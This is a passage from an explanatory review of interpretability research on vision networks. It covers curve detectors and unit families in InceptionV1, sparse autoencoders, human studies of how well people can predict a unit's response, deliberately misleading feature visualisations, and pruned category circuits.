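Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested ten curve-detecting units in several ways, concentrating on one of them. Without seeing that unit's output, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves in the right orientation, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The unit's output differed clearly between these categories, and the patches that activated it most were reliably curves.

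However, the unit has a positive output for only 11 per cent of patches, and most of these outputs are small. The team multiplied each output by how often it occurs, because simply counting patches would give most of the weight to cases where the unit has little influence on later layers. For example, if 900 patches each produce an output of 1 and 100 each produce 30, the 100 patches supply 3,000 of the total 3,900, or 77 per cent. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55 per cent of the unit's total output.

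That leaves 45 per cent for patches that Cammarata did not label as curves. Cammarata and colleagues attribute these to noise and labelling errors, because when the team visualised the fourth-layer units that had activated the detector, many of the patches seemed to contain faint curves. This evidence is partly circular because many of those units are themselves curve detectors, so visualising them would tend to show curves even if they had responded to something else.

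Artificial images avoid the labelling problem. Drawings of curves with the right orientation and radius raised a detector's output to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Angles gave weaker responses, which grew as the corners became rounder. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. When the team rotated photographs that activated one detector, its response faded and the next detector's rose. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawn curve could change the output by several standard deviations.

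In the most demanding test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built the detectors from scratch. For *Curve Circuits*, they set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how lines and early curves combine. Its units responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations in approximately the same way as InceptionV1's. The mechanism they describe therefore works, but a match on drawn curves does not rule out other influences on how the trained units respond to photographs.

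Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but they said they had only anecdotal evidence that different networks learn the same units.

### Other unit families

The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 units, many of which fall into families that detect the same pattern in different orientations or colours:

| Layer | Common or notable families |
|---|---|
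| Second | Edges with light and dark interchangeable, colour contrasts, broad patterns |
| Third | Lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves, corners, textures, colours with a contrasting surround |
| Fourth | Curves, small circles and eyes, triangles, fine texture beside coarse texture, absence of colour |
| Fifth | Object boundaries, larger curves, circles, spirals, fur that parts in a given direction, crude heads |

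People defined these families by hand, and some are only convenient categories. Many fifth-layer units do not fit any simple description. Automatic labels are not always better. One such method matched a fifth-layer unit to cats, but the unit apparently detects left-pointing whiskers.

The "absence of colour" units are a clear example of weights that make sense only when the channels are labelled. Almost all of their large weights are negative and connect to colour detectors, so any colour in the image reduces the output.

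The units that respond to fine texture beside coarse texture were unexpected. They help detect object boundaries, for instance where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out that they also respond to texture changes within an object, so they are not boundary detectors themselves. Some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that the brain might contain similar cells. Ding and colleagues later found two-part cells in mouse V1 that may be a match, because most of them prefer finer detail in one part of the receptive field than in the other.

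Reading weights becomes much harder when units are polysemantic. If two connected units each have five meanings, the weight between them covers 25 possible pairs of meanings. Olah and colleagues traced one example back to a middle-layer unit that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, and has no separate car unit. This is consistent with superposition, because the network had separated cars from dogs before it mixed them.

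### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful combinations of units instead of interpreting each unit alone. It is a small network trained on the outputs of one layer of a larger network. If x is the list of the layer's outputs at one position in the image, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, meaning a particular mixture of units, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. A standard version calculates fᵢ(x) with a weighted sum and a rectifier. Training reduces

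‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

where x̂ is the approximation. The first term measures the error, and the second favours explanations with few active features. This is Olshausen and Field's sparse coding applied to a layer's outputs instead of to pixels. Multiplying by ‖dᵢ‖ serves the same purpose as rescaling the patterns did there.

In the earlier superposition example, one feature activates units 1 and 2 together, giving (1, 1, 0, 0). If each direction is a single unit, two features must be active and the penalty is 2λ. If one feature has the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours giving the combination its own direction if it occurs often enough.

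Gorton trained such autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. Gorton trained each one on about 5 billion samples of a layer's outputs, sampling positions with strong activity more often because most background positions have very little. In the fifth layer, the autoencoder covered only the branch with 5 by 5 filters, which contains the curve detectors.

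The ten curve units do not cover all orientations evenly. Cammarata and colleagues noticed the gaps and suggested that "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations, help fill them. Some features in Gorton's autoencoder closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled several of the gaps. When Gorton tested these new features on drawn curves, they responded to orientations for which no single unit existed.

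One double curve unit contributed mainly to three features. Two of these detected a single curve each, and the third detected both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ rose, the feature that detected both curves became weaker and the other two became stronger. This supports the idea that the unit combines two separate features, but it also shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend on λ, which the researcher chooses.

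Gorton found similar improvements elsewhere. A second-layer unit that nobody had been able to classify contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. In the fifth layer, a unit for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents these as examples, without systematically counting how many features were interpretable. The tests measured what activates the new features but not whether later layers use them.

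### Can people predict a unit's response?

A picture of a unit's preferred pattern should help people predict how the unit responds to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with InceptionV1. Participants saw one photograph that activated a channel strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to choose the strongly activating one. For reference, they also saw nine images with very high activations for the channel and nine with very low ones. These were either photographs or feature visualisations.

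| Experiment | Photographs as references | Visualisations as references |
|---|---|---|
| First, 10 participants | 92% | 82% |
| Second, 23 participants, same display | 91% | 72% |
| Second, one high-output reference only | 73% | about 65% |

Participants did better with the visualisations than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but photographs helped more. In the first experiment, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Neither familiarity with convolutional networks nor choosing channels whose visualisations looked especially clear made a significant difference.

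Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this test on the grounds that people want to understand how networks respond to natural images. That justifies using it to measure how well people predict a unit's responses, but not how well they identify what causes them. If the reference photographs show clocks and one of the test photographs does too, a participant can choose correctly without noticing that the unit responds to curves.

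In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the same task to test whether larger or newer networks have units that are easier to interpret. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. They left out the very first convolutional layers because people can inspect those filters directly.

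With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent on every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. Scores were no higher for networks with more parameters or more training images. People scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than on InceptionV1, the oldest network in the test. Photographs again helped more than visualisations in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two. The researchers did not make visualisations for the transformers because there was no generally accepted method.

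One ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks gave much better visualisations than the ordinary version, probably because gradient ascent could raise its activations with fewer meaningless patterns. But even the 80 per cent score came from an easy test, which used the most and least activating photographs. Scores fell sharply when the differences in activation were smaller.

These experiments tested single units. If networks spread features over many units, we would expect poor scores, and asking people about the features that sparse autoencoders find would be a fairer test of recent methods.

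### Misleading visualisations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. They started with two InceptionV1 units, one for feathers with output F and one for doughnuts with output D. They then trained a classifier to give E = 1 for photographs and E = 0 for the noisy or artificial images that appear during feature visualisation. A new unit combines them roughly as follows:

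A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. With D = 5, F = 8 and k = 1,000, a photograph gives 0 + 8 = 8, the feather response. During visualisation, E is 0 and the unit gives 5 + 0 = 5, so gradient ascent draws a doughnut. When they manipulated every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

A second method, which needed no classifier, added filters that stay inactive for photographs but take over at the much higher outputs that visualisation usually reaches. With these filters, all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

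Few people would sabotage a network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined normal ones. If a visualisation for the class "cat" shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate mostly the same earlier-layer units as photographs of cats. But they found that the network processed visualisations and photographs largely along different paths. They also proved that feature visualisation can guarantee a correct description only for a very restricted set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

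Geirhos and colleagues still regard visualisations as useful, and their results do not undermine the case for the curve detectors, which also rests on photographs, drawings and weights. Anyone who traced the sabotaged unit's weights would find its connections to the doughnut unit and the classifier. The results are a reason not to name a deep unit from its visualisation alone, which is how many people first encounter these pictures.

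### Methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies add more checks to these methods or apply them to larger parts of a network. In 2025, Bozoukov applied sparse autoencoders to later layers of InceptionV1 to study its branches. The images that Ding and colleagues constructed for mouse V1 cells in 2026 are also a form of feature visualisation. The real cells' responses are good evidence that those images did not merely exploit faults in the model.

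Another approach looks for the connections a network needs to recognise a whole category. Andrade (2025) removed connections from a network while trying to preserve the behaviour of one output unit, such as the unit for a particular kind of object. Andrade then adjusted a single bias to correct the overall level of the remaining circuit, and tested it on 30 new images per category. The circuits averaged 47.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 52.3 per cent for the full network.

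*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that a median of 5 per cent of the connections was enough to reach 85 per cent of the full network's score. With about 13 per cent, the score often rose well above the full network's. The paper proposes that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between categories, and that pruning removes some of the interference. However, a circuit that outperforms the full network is not a faithful copy of it, and knowing which connections are sufficient does not explain what the intermediate units detect.
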